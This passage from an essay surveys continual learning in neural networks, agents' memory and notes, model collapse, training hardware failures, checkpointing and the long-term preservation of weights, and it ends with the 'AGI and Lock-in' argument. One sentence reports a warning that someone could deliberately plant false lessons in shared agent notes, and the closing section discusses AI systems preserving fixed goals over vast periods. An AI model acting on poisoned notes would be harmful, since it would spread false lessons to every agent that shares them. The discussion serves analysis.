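Their remedy, which resets nothing, is to replace 30% of the ordinary updates throughout training with samples of the English text that would otherwise appear only in the second half. This improved both the model's English and its overall performance. An AI company can easily do this once it has assembled its training data, but a mind that has to keep learning for centuries can't sample discoveries that people have yet to make.

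### Generations against one long lifetime

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested turnover most directly in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, comparing a series of short-lived learners with one long-lived learner. Each new generation starts with random weights. While practising, a newcomer can watch a member of the previous generation do the same task, but has no access to that learner's inner workings. The older learner is always visible at first, then appears less and less often until the newcomer works alone. Newcomers are rewarded only for doing the task well, not for imitation, so they must learn when the older learner is worth copying.

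In the Memory Sequence task, an agent has to discover a hidden string of up to 24 digits by guessing each digit in turn. After one generation of accumulation, the agents did better than a single agent trained for the length of five generations. In Goal Sequence, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid and has to find the right order to visit its targets. The generations again did better than one continuous run of equal length. In a version of the travelling-salesperson problem with 24 cities, whose positions the agent can't fully see, the agents needed two generations to do better than a single agent trained for the length of five, and later generations improved much less.

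Cook and colleagues attribute the long-lived agent's poor results to primacy bias, meaning that it settled too early on a mediocre way of doing the task. To check, they reset its last two layers from time to time, and its scores rose. Combining resets with generations worked better than either alone. In this combination, only the second generation started from scratch. After that, the researchers reset the last layers and kept the rest of the network, and the agent could still observe its predecessors.

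The comparison may favor the generations. The researchers say that both sides had the same total experience, but their formula multiplies the number of generations by the length of a lifetime and leaves out the number of agents in each generation, which was five in Memory Sequence. Two generations of five agents use ten lifetimes of training, while the long-lived agent had five. The extra training probably matters less than it seems, because an agent that has stopped improving gains little from more time, but five agents also have five chances to avoid a bad start. A fairer test would compare the generations with the best of several long-lived agents.

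The tasks are also tiny. The Memory Sequence and travelling-salesperson experiments each ran in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They show that a long-lived learner can get stuck where a series of new learners does not, but they don't show how often this would happen to a large model with varied experience.

Cook and colleagues also studied a faster kind of accumulation, in which the weights stay fixed and each generation learns only by updating its short-term memory. Agents must first be trained for this by practising alongside a teacher with access to the full answer. Agents with very accurate teachers were worse at building on earlier generations, apparently because they had learned to follow instead of exploring. Agents whose teachers made some mistakes went on to outperform those teachers, but watching teachers that were too random didn't help.

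### Restarting with the records intact

Most of these remedies discard something. Continual backpropagation discards units, resets discard layers, and Cook's generations discard whole networks. Even L2 regularization shrinks every weight slightly. This supports the view that replacing the old helps knowledge grow, at least for networks trained by today's methods. A network that never discards or weakens anything will probably become worse and worse at learning.

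Unlike a person's successor, a new network can have all of its predecessor's data, as in Nikishin's experiment, and learn things from it that the predecessor could not. The engineers lose computing time by restarting, but they can keep what the old network discovered.

The computing needed to train a network depends on how often engineers restart it. Suppose a library grows by one unit of data a year, and studying one unit takes one unit of computing. Over 20 years, a network that never restarted would use 20 units. Retraining from scratch on the whole library every year would use 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. If the engineers trained from scratch only in year 1 and each time the library doubled, in years 2, 4, 8 and 16, and trained it only on the new data in the other years, the total would be 46. This schedule works as long as the network stays plastic while its library doubles, and a larger network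 should stay plastic for longer.

The Zyphra researchers tested their models' ability to learn by teaching a copy some Vietnamese and then discarding the copy. An owner could use the same test to tell when a network was about to start losing that ability, and then teach each new subject to a separate copy of an earlier, more plastic checkpoint. The resulting specialists would learn well, but each would lack what the others knew, and combining their knowledge in one network would bring back the original problem.

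None of these studies shows that one network can learn indefinitely and also keep everything it has learned. Dohare and colleagues either did not test old tasks or kept training on the old pictures, and the Zyphra study measured only new learning. The experiments show that turnover inside a network can restore its ability to learn. They give much less evidence about how much old skill the network loses as a result, which matters most when nobody has kept the old data.

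The data a network learned from will often be gone by the time the network wears out, which makes replacing it much more like replacing a person. A robot's owner may not save every hour of video, and a company may have to delete its customers' conversations. The old weights are then the only record of what the network learned from that data, so a successor must either copy them or use the old network as a teacher. Copying the weights also copies whatever had made the old network hard to teach. A teacher passes on only what comes up in the lessons, and Cook's agents did best when the teacher was sometimes wrong and eventually left them to work alone.

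## Whether AI agents and successive models build on earlier experience

AI companies mostly avoid wearing out a model's ability to learn, because they stop training it before release. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini then answer questions for months with the same weights. During that time, these systems can build on their experience only outside the weights or through their successors.

### Where experience goes when the weights stay fixed

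Companies have several reasons not to let a released model's weights change with use. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, new training can make a model forget what it learned earlier, and if a model learned from everybody, hostile users could teach it to be racist. Customers also want consistency. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today", says Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect, in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

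Experience can still survive in the context, which is the text a model can read while it works. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. An agent that read a novel's worth of text a day would fill that in under a month. So developers also give agents notes, which software searches for anything relevant to the current job, and skills, which are written procedures or small programs that the agent saves for reuse.

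Developers can also collect records of what happened and later use them to train the next model or an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model's frozen ones. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write all of these as one update:

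(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that uses e to update θ and s. A deployed agent's weights don't change (θ′ = θ), so everything it learns has to be stored in s.

This is close to the indexed list that Turing's machine kept. An agent's transcript is the list, and search software indexes it. But adding to the list doesn't improve the model's weights, and the list holds only what the agent can put into words or code. Copying the weights passes on skills that the agent can't put into words, but an agent that learns only by taking notes doesn't add to those skills.

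### How much the missing ability matters

In a June 2025 blog post, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one, and argued that no set of instructions would be good enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on Patel's podcast some months later.

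Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Others quoted in Transformer doubt it needs a separate solution. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and Zvi Mowshowitz expects models to transform the world even if they never learn on the job.

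Part of this dispute is about what counts as learning. Lambert could be right about office work, where most of what a new employee needs to know is where things are and how the boss likes them. Notes work well for that kind of knowledge, but much less well for learning to play the saxophone.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) side with Patel in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, writing that the ability to learn as humans do "remains out of reach for current AI models". According to The Indian Express' summary of their argument, *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, people do much of the learning work in today's systems, with engineers collecting the data, designing the training and rebuilding the model when conditions change.

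Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that would direct its own learning. System A learns by watching and predicting, and System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M controls which of them learns at any moment and from what, as a toddler switches between watching an adult and trying something. System M stays fixed during an agent's life. The researchers would improve it by running millions of simulated lives and selecting the versions that learn best, so an agent that learned throughout its life would still depend on generational turnover.

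Since then, laboratories have mainly deployed better record-keeping. Zhao and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have set procedures for memory and skills but let the agent choose some of what to keep. Google has gone further in research. Its Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module changes its own weights when something surprising happens. A later prototype, Hope, has several parts that update at different speeds. Google reports that Hope did better than a standard design on language tests, but Goodhart says the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting.

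Continual learning in the weights seems to work for some narrow industrial models. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years, where keeping all the old sensor data was impractical. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. However, predicting when a machine needs maintenance is a much narrower task than general work. The frontier agents tested in October and November 2026 still had fixed weights, so Douglas's prediction had not come true in those products, unless keeping good notes counts as fulfilling it.

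### Running the same agent with and without its past

Researchers can test whether notes and transcripts help by running the same system on the same problems with and without its earlier experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) did this in *Continual Learning Bench* for twelve combinations of model and memory software on six tasks, averaging five runs of each task.

In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers what it learned from the first few questions should need far fewer queries for the rest. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change some formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

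Asawa and colleagues measure learning as

gain = (score with past − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without its earlier experience and 40 with it has a gain of 25%, because it has gained 20 of the 80 points it was missing. Subtracting the first score matters because a strong model can do well without learning anything.

All twelve systems did better on average with access to their earlier experience than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole transcript in its context did best, at 25.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same setup did worst, at 6.2%. Even the best system learned very little on three of the six tasks: poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase, and inferring how a disease spreads from a series of flawed studies.

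Keeping the plain transcript worked better than most of the special memory software. With GPT-5.4, the transcript produced a 20.1% gain, compared with 7.8% for a notepad the model edited itself and 8.6% for a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, at more than three times the cost of the transcript. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, matched the transcript's gain but scored lower overall. Turing's unedited list therefore compares well with more complex alternatives. But the longest task had only 90 items, and an agent that worked for years would eventually have to summarise or discard some of its record.

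Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, made a similar comparison for machine-learning research. An agent was given data and usually had 30 minutes to build the best predictor it could before moving on to a related problem. One version resumed the same session each time, with its old transcript, code and results, while the other started every problem with an empty workspace. Five agents each faced 32 problems on which experience could help, drawn from nine families such as forecasting traffic or electricity use.

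The scores below run from 0 to 100. The speed measure is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the half hour.

| Agent | Gain in speed | Gain in final score (mean) | Gain in final score (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

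All five agents found good solutions sooner when they could use their earlier experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. The gap between its mean and median suggests that a few problems account for most of its improvement. Averaged across the agents, the version with experience was ahead by 24 points a quarter of the way through and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

Much of the gain in speed came from getting started sooner. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier when it had access to its earlier experience. The score counts as zero until the first valid solution, so a 70-point solution that arrives nine minutes earlier adds 21 points to the half-hour average, which is about equal to Kimi K3's entire gain. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of both the wait for the first solution and its quality, the gain turned negative for every agent, so experience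 didn't make the agents better at improving their first solutions.

The smaller gains are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, its speed gains varied by up to 7 points, which is about as large as three of the five gains in the table.

An agent can also learn quickly and then stop improving. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedCLBench*, had agents do household jobs in a simulated home, choosing each action from a list. Without practice, eight combinations of model and software completed 8% of the advanced jobs on average. After practising on two simpler jobs each, they completed about 35% with a full record of the practice and 30% with only a written summary. A single practice job brought most of the benefit, and further ones made no consistent difference. The agents also chose fewer impossible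 actions after practice, so they may have learned how the simulation worked more than how to do the jobs.

### An exam without a control group

Zhao and colleagues built an exam that is larger and more realistic than these tests, but it can't show whether past experience helps. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job. In one task, an engineer must decide which bug fixes affect a company's chips, then diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, get them through a security review and write to customers about chips already sold. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and the agent must pass each to unlock the next. The agent's weights stay fixed, while its notes and skills carry over from task to task.

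The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. When it received feedback on its failures and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. The second attempt raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points.

That figure measures the value of feedback and another try. Zhao and colleagues say that measuring what retained knowledge contributes would require running the systems with their memories erased between tasks, which they did not do. Among agents that had two attempts at each assignment, a median of 55% of those that passed the first passed the second, while 80% of those that passed the fourth passed the fifth. This increase does not establish that the agents learned, because they only reached the fifth assignment on tasks that suited them.

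The low scores are partly due to strict marking. The average assignment has a checklist of 27 items, and the agent must satisfy all of them. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass an assignment of that length only 44% of the time. In a sample, the automatic marker disagreed with human markers on about 3% of items, which would be nearly one per average assignment, and a single item wrongly marked as failed can fail the whole assignment. The exam is good evidence that agents can't yet reliably finish long professional jobs, but it provides only weak evidence of the reasons.

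An agent's performance depends partly on the software around its model. Zhao and colleagues ran six models in two programs that manage an agent's tools and memory, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With two attempts allowed, every model did better in Hermes-Agent, by 11 percentage points on average. Some of that difference may come from better memory and some from better tools, but without a run with the memory erased, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

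### Lessons that mislead

Agents often drew the wrong lessons from experience. In the database task, they tended to keep an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. This resembles primacy bias in networks that are still training, although the agents' weights never change. In the disease task, agents picked up coincidences in one study and applied them to the next.

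Qin and colleagues saw research agents apply an earlier lesson to a problem it didn't fit, and replace a good solution with one that looked better only on the practice data. They also tested whether the content of notes matters by giving a fresh agent, before each forecasting problem, notes from earlier problems in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or nothing. Relevant notes gave three of the four agents a better first solution than unrelated notes did, but slowed their later search. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, started worse with relevant notes and then found good solutions much faster. For two agents, relevant and unrelated notes improved the final result by about the same amount, so perhaps any reminder to work systematically would have helped as much.

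Many agents could easily pool experience by sharing notes, without changing their weights. But a false lesson would spread to all of them at once, and they might not eventually forget it as people do. Qin and colleagues warn that somebody could plant a false lesson deliberately. Agents could reduce these risks by recording where each lesson came from and when it applies, and by checking it before relying on it, which people don't do very well either.

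### Replacing the model

An agent rarely keeps the same model for long. According to Epoch AI's data for 2026, the median leading AI model holds the lead for only about seven weeks. Asawa and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 as frontier models in June 2026, and by October Zhao and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. A model usually stays in service long after it loses the lead, but not for as long as a human career. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, for example, after 22 months.

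When a company upgrades an agent, it can replace the model (θ in the update formula) and keep the notes (s). A better model should get more out of the same notes, but none of these tests changed the model midway, so they don't show whether a successor can use notes that a different model wrote for itself.

The successor also inherits a great deal through the laboratory. It usually trains on much of the same data, with improved versions of the same code, some of which earlier models wrote. The laboratory carries over its methods, including its knowledge of what failed. Material used to test one model can also help train the next. Zhao and colleagues suggest using their exam this way, so a later model may train on the assignments that Opus 5 failed.

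Sometimes the successor inherits weights or outputs directly. In a January 2025 report, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had started its R1 model from the weights of an earlier model, V3-Base, instead of from random numbers. It then trained smaller models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on about 800,000 examples that its own models had produced. For most of these examples, DeepSeek had kept only the solutions that reached the right answer.

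Newer models aren't always better at a given job. Zhao and colleagues compared three generations of Google's Gemini Flash using the same software. With one attempt per assignment, Gemini 3.6 passed 21.0% of assignments, Gemini 3.7 passed 25.3%, and Gemini 3.8 passed 21.2%. Replacing a whole model risks this kind of loss, though one run of one test doesn't prove that Google lost anything important between versions. A laboratory that has kept the older weights can at least compare them with the new ones.

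### When models learn from models

A laboratory that trains each model on its predecessor's output might pass on errors along with knowledge. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on text the previous one had produced. Quality declined with each generation, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits when given a prompt about medieval church-building.

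When each model is trained only on its predecessor's output, rare material disappears first. If one document in a thousand mentions a certain bird, a sample of a thousand documents has about a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on that sample won't write about the bird, so no later generation can learn of it. Errors in common material also accumulate, because each model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

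This chain replaced all the data each time, which a sensible laboratory wouldn't do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in the mix, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it. For a simple linear model, if E is the error of the first generation, the error after n generations is

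replacing the data: E × n

adding to it: at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times as large if each generation replaces the data, but at most 1.55 times as large if each adds to them. When data are added, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size, however many generations follow, because the tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the pool and its errors have much less influence. In experiments with small language models and image generators, adding to the data also prevented model collapse.

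Keeping the original data and adding each model's output makes the training pool grow, so each generation takes more computing than the last. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024) that training on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool leads to a slow decline instead of a runaway one. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues define collapse more strictly, as the point where more data stops improving the model. By that definition, even one synthetic example in a thousand can cause collapse.

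Shumailov's models learned from whatever earlier models produced, whereas Henrich's toolmakers copy the best example they can find. DeepSeek came much closer to the toolmakers' approach by having its models write many solutions and keeping the correct ones. This filtering works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but less well in history or medicine, where checking may take an archive or a clinical trial. Old human-written text keeps models from drifting away from what people knew when it was written, but it doesn't include later discoveries.

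### The model in storage and the laboratory that made it

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, but a model can survive this way without learning anything. Opus 3 could answer questions for centuries, and even if its conversations were saved, its weights would stay the same unless somebody trained them. The result would then arguably be a new model.

At present, the learner that does not die is the laboratory with its records. It keeps the data, code, test results and old weights, and can use what it learned from each model to build the next. It also avoids loss of plasticity by starting new networks. An agent that keeps notes learns in a similar way on a smaller scale, but so far it does so poorly. Its notes help it progress faster at first, but its final results are usually about the same as they would be without them.

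This makes Turing's undying machine look more like an old university than he probably intended. Unlike a university, an AI laboratory can start a new model from an old model's weights. But much of what its models do never reaches its records, because the lessons are often in a customer's private notes or in conversations that the company has to delete. Its staff also know things that nobody has written down, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave for a competitor.

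## Whether stored knowledge can outlast failing hardware

An AI laboratory can build on its old models only while it still has their weights and records, and all the chips and disks that hold them eventually fail. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can be more reliable than its parts if the parts are good enough. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed this from animal brains, which carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

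### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Suppose a component stores one bit by copying it back to itself every cycle, and makes a mistake once in 200 copies on average. After 100 cycles the bit is right 68% of the time, and after 500 it is hardly better than chance. According to Gács (1986), information held anywhere during a computation decays, so something must actively maintain it.

The simplest remedy is to run three identical machines and accept whatever answer at least two of them give. The component that counts the votes can fail too. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the vote-counter with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

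ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each machine is wrong 1% of the time and the vote-counter is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 0.13% of the time. Most of that error comes from the vote-counter, and a system built this way can never be more reliable than its vote-counter.

A long computation needs a vote after every few steps. If the component error rate, ε, is below one-sixth, repeated voting holds the computation's error rate slightly above ε. Above that threshold, errors build up faster than voting removes them, and the chance of a wrong answer approaches one-half. Von Neumann's proof for circuits in general requires better components, with an error rate below 0.73%. Its construction also triples the number of components for every extra step, so a 160-step calculation would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them.

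His more practical method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. After each step, extra circuits bring the wires in a bundle back towards agreement, for example by taking the majority signal from groups of three, so only many simultaneous errors can do harm. This works for component error rates up to about 1%. At 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails about 3% of the time, and one of 10,000 wires fails about three times in 10 billion. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run eight hours between errors.

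He thought this impractical with the technology of the time. Modern components are so much more reliable that they need far less redundancy. Server memory, for instance, typically stores eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single wrong bit.

The proof assumes that every component has the same fixed chance of error, whatever its inputs or history. Von Neumann called this unrealistic. The assumption that errors are independent is even more important, because if a fault affects two of the three machines in the same way, the majority vote will produce the wrong result.

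### How often the hardware fails

Most training runs need all their chips to work at the same time, so even rare failures become a constant problem. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link in a cluster of 100,000 chips lasted five years on average, the first failure would still come within half an hour. (Five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes.)

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which works out to about one every four hours. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, say that the run had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches all 466 interruptions, including the 47 that Meta planned.

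Newer clusters fail at broadly similar rates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta run on about 32,000 chips, and one every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for an earlier Meta job on 1,024 chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the time between interruptions makes these figures comparable.

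| Source | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-years per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | about 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.5 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

The fourth row assumes eight chips per server. If that is right, the 100,000-chip cluster failed almost three times as often per chip as the 32,000-chip one, unless failures were counted differently in the two clusters. The table doesn't show how long chips last, because many of the interruptions came from software and a reboot fixed some of the others.

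When engineers fix one kind of fault, another tends to become the most common. Faulty computation used to cause the most interruptions at Meta, but by the 32,000-chip run it caused 7.4% of them, and faults in the chips' memory had become the most common cause, at 23%.

### Wrong answers without a warning

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash because the faulty chip produces a wrong answer and no error message. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) traces the problem to circuits that the chip's error protection doesn't cover. The cause is usually a hidden defect that does harm only under certain conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025).

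Meta blamed silent data corruption for six of the interruptions to Llama 3 training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Google estimated it happened every week or two during Gemini training. These numbers are probably too low because they leave out errors that went undetected.

In Meta's 32,000-chip run, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

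The pooling that Hinton describes can spread such an error to every copy. If one of 10,000 copies wrongly computes that a weight should change by 10 million, averaging changes that weight by about 1,000 in every copy, which is still far too much. A majority vote would reject the bad value, but voting requires several machines to do the same calculation, and pooled copies are useful because each trains on different data. Engineers can screen out absurd values, but a small error looks like the normal variation between copies trained on different data.

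Salpekar and colleagues find faulty machines by giving several machines an identical piece of training and comparing the results. Standard diagnostic tests are less reliable. Wan and colleagues report that at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, Nvidia's tool detects only about 70% of the machines with silent corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a different approach, which is to watch for suspicious updates and redo the latest training step when one appears. This worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

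The largest errors don't always do the most damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. If nobody notices the damage, the next checkpoint and all its backups will contain it. Engineers therefore also need to keep some checkpoints from before the fault began.

### How often to save

Engineers restart a crashed run from its last checkpoint, so frequent saving leaves them less work to redo, but each save takes time. If a save takes C minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and engineers save every T minutes, the share of time they lose is roughly

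C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, each of which comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule, after John Young's 1974 formula and John Daly's 2006 refinement:

T = √(2CM)

If a save takes one minute and failures come every 180 minutes, engineers lose the least time by saving every 19 minutes, and that loss is about 10.5%. With ten times as many machines, failures come every 18 minutes. The best interval is then 6 minutes, and the loss rises to about a third.

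The rule is only rough at that point, because it assumes that failures are rare compared with saves and that restarting is instant. A fuller calculation, in which failures arrive at random and can also happen during a save, gives a loss of about 30% instead of 33%. Restarts matter much more. If each one takes 10 minutes and can fail, only about 40% of the time is useful.

Salpekar and colleagues make a similar estimate for Meta's cluster of 100,000 chips. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes 10 minutes, ordinary training would progress for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

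*FFTrainer* (2025) explains that a large model's checkpoint is too big to write to disk within one training step, and that copying it out of the chips' memory interrupts their work. A system from ByteDance copies the checkpoint to ordinary memory and then to other machines while the chips keep computing. This cuts the pause for each save from 7–13 seconds to a few hundredths of a second. The system can therefore save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, and a crash loses little more than one step of work.

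Restarts have also become faster. ByteDance keeps a few spare machines ready, and when engineers can't quickly find the faulty machine, they remove a whole group of about eight. One three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that dealing with failures took 56% of the training time for OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 language model.

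Meta handles chip failures in its largest cluster by restarting only part of it. The chips work in groups of several thousand, each holding a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the others carry on. When the group returns, it fetches the current weights from the others, contributes zeros to the next exchange of weight changes, and receives the same update as the other groups, so its copy matches theirs again. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this shortens the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raises useful time from 44% to 80%. They found no significant effect on the quality of the finished model in tests with 256 chips, but had to extrapolate from those tests to the full cluster.

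Hardware failure therefore slows the training of large models but doesn't set a fixed limit on their size. Copying also has a practical benefit, since each working group is a backup for the one that failed.

### Keeping the files

Preserving a finished model is much easier than training one. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. An owner can afford many copies, and they don't all have to work at the same time.

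Suppose that an owner keeps three copies, that each has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, and that replacing a lost one takes a day. The knowledge disappears only if the other two copies fail before the owner has replaced the first. If λ is the yearly chance of losing one copy and t is the repair time in years, the first loss has a yearly chance of about 3λ, and the chance that both of the others fail during the repair is (λt)². The yearly chance of losing everything is therefore about

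3λ³t²

This comes to 2 in 100 billion. The average time to lose all three copies would be about 44 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

That assumes somebody notices each loss immediately. If a loss goes unnoticed for a year, the risk rises to 3 in a million, about 130,000 times as high. Mary Baker and colleagues concluded in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2006) that the best ways to protect stored data are to find hidden faults quickly, automate repairs and make the copies more independent of each other.

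Independence is the hardest of these to achieve. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single event destroys every copy, that risk is more than 4 million times the risk from separate failures. Over a thousand years, it adds up to almost 10%. A fourth copy would help only if it were safe from whatever threatened the other three.

An ordinary fault or accident can affect every copy of a model at once. In Salpekar and colleagues' run, a bug in the built-in software of some solid-state drives made them stop accepting new data. If every copy is on the same type of drive, the same bug could affect them all within a short time. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no backup elsewhere. ByteDance guards against smaller accidents of this kind by storing each machine's backup outside the group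 of machines likely to fail with it.

People can also destroy every copy without any fault in the hardware. An administrator with access to all the copies can delete them, by mistake or on purpose, and a court or government can order their deletion. A company that runs out of money may stop paying for storage, and a war can destroy data centres in several cities at once. Because the weights are valuable, companies that fear theft have good reason to keep only a few copies in well-guarded places, which makes losing them all more likely. Encryption makes it safer to spread copies around, but losing the key makes every copy unreadable.

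Files may also survive after nobody can read them. The BBC's Domesday Project of 1986 recorded a survey of British life on video discs that needed a special player and computer. By 2002 few working players were left, and researchers had to write software that imitated the old machine. Weights should be easier to rescue than most old files, because a network is mainly a long list of numbers and a fairly short program of multiplications and additions. The network doesn't need the chip it was trained on, but its owner does need to keep the program, the order of the numbers and the table that turns word-pieces into numbers. Without these, a file of 2 trillion bytes would be very hard to interpret.

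### Preserving information for trillions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider much longer periods in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can do. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of a group's values without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

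The argument for preservation is that digital storage can hold very complex values, error correction can keep the record exact, and copies in distant places can survive local disasters. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. AI systems would not have to be replaced this way, and they could also do the checking and repairs.

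The arithmetic of independent failures supports these long periods. A fourth copy in the earlier example would make the chance of losing everything about 27,000 times smaller. The data would then have a better than 99.9% chance of surviving a trillion years, as long as someone kept replacing broken copies. Von Neumann found the same pattern in an estimate for the brain, where making the bundles only about a fifth larger raised the time between serious errors from six months to 10,000 years.

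Shared causes of failure are harder to rule out over trillions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this, and argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt such an institution. Their claim assumes that AGI is possible, that the institution has enough resources to maintain itself, and that no rival is strong enough to stop it. These are large political assumptions, which error correction can't guarantee. They argue that such preservation would be feasible, not that it is likely.

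A more technical objection is that error correction protects a file but not what a system does with it. If an AI's goals were in a separate file that the rest of the system never changed, storing that file safely would preserve them. In a neural network, goals and knowledge probably share weights, so learning could alter both. Ellen's reply about checksums applies here too, because a perfect copy of a system can still have effects on the world that nobody intended.

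An institution could keep its AI systems' goals from drifting by regularly restarting the systems from their original weights, but each restart would erase most of what they had learned. A system that must never change its values may therefore have to learn much less than one whose values can change. *AGI and Lock-in* thus gives better support to the claim that machine knowledge can last than to the claim that it will compound.

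The objection is much weaker for knowledge in general. A proof or a set of measurements stays the same even if its readers' goals change. Someone has to keep copying and checking the files, but that takes far less work than discovering what is in them.

### Keeping knowledge and keeping it running

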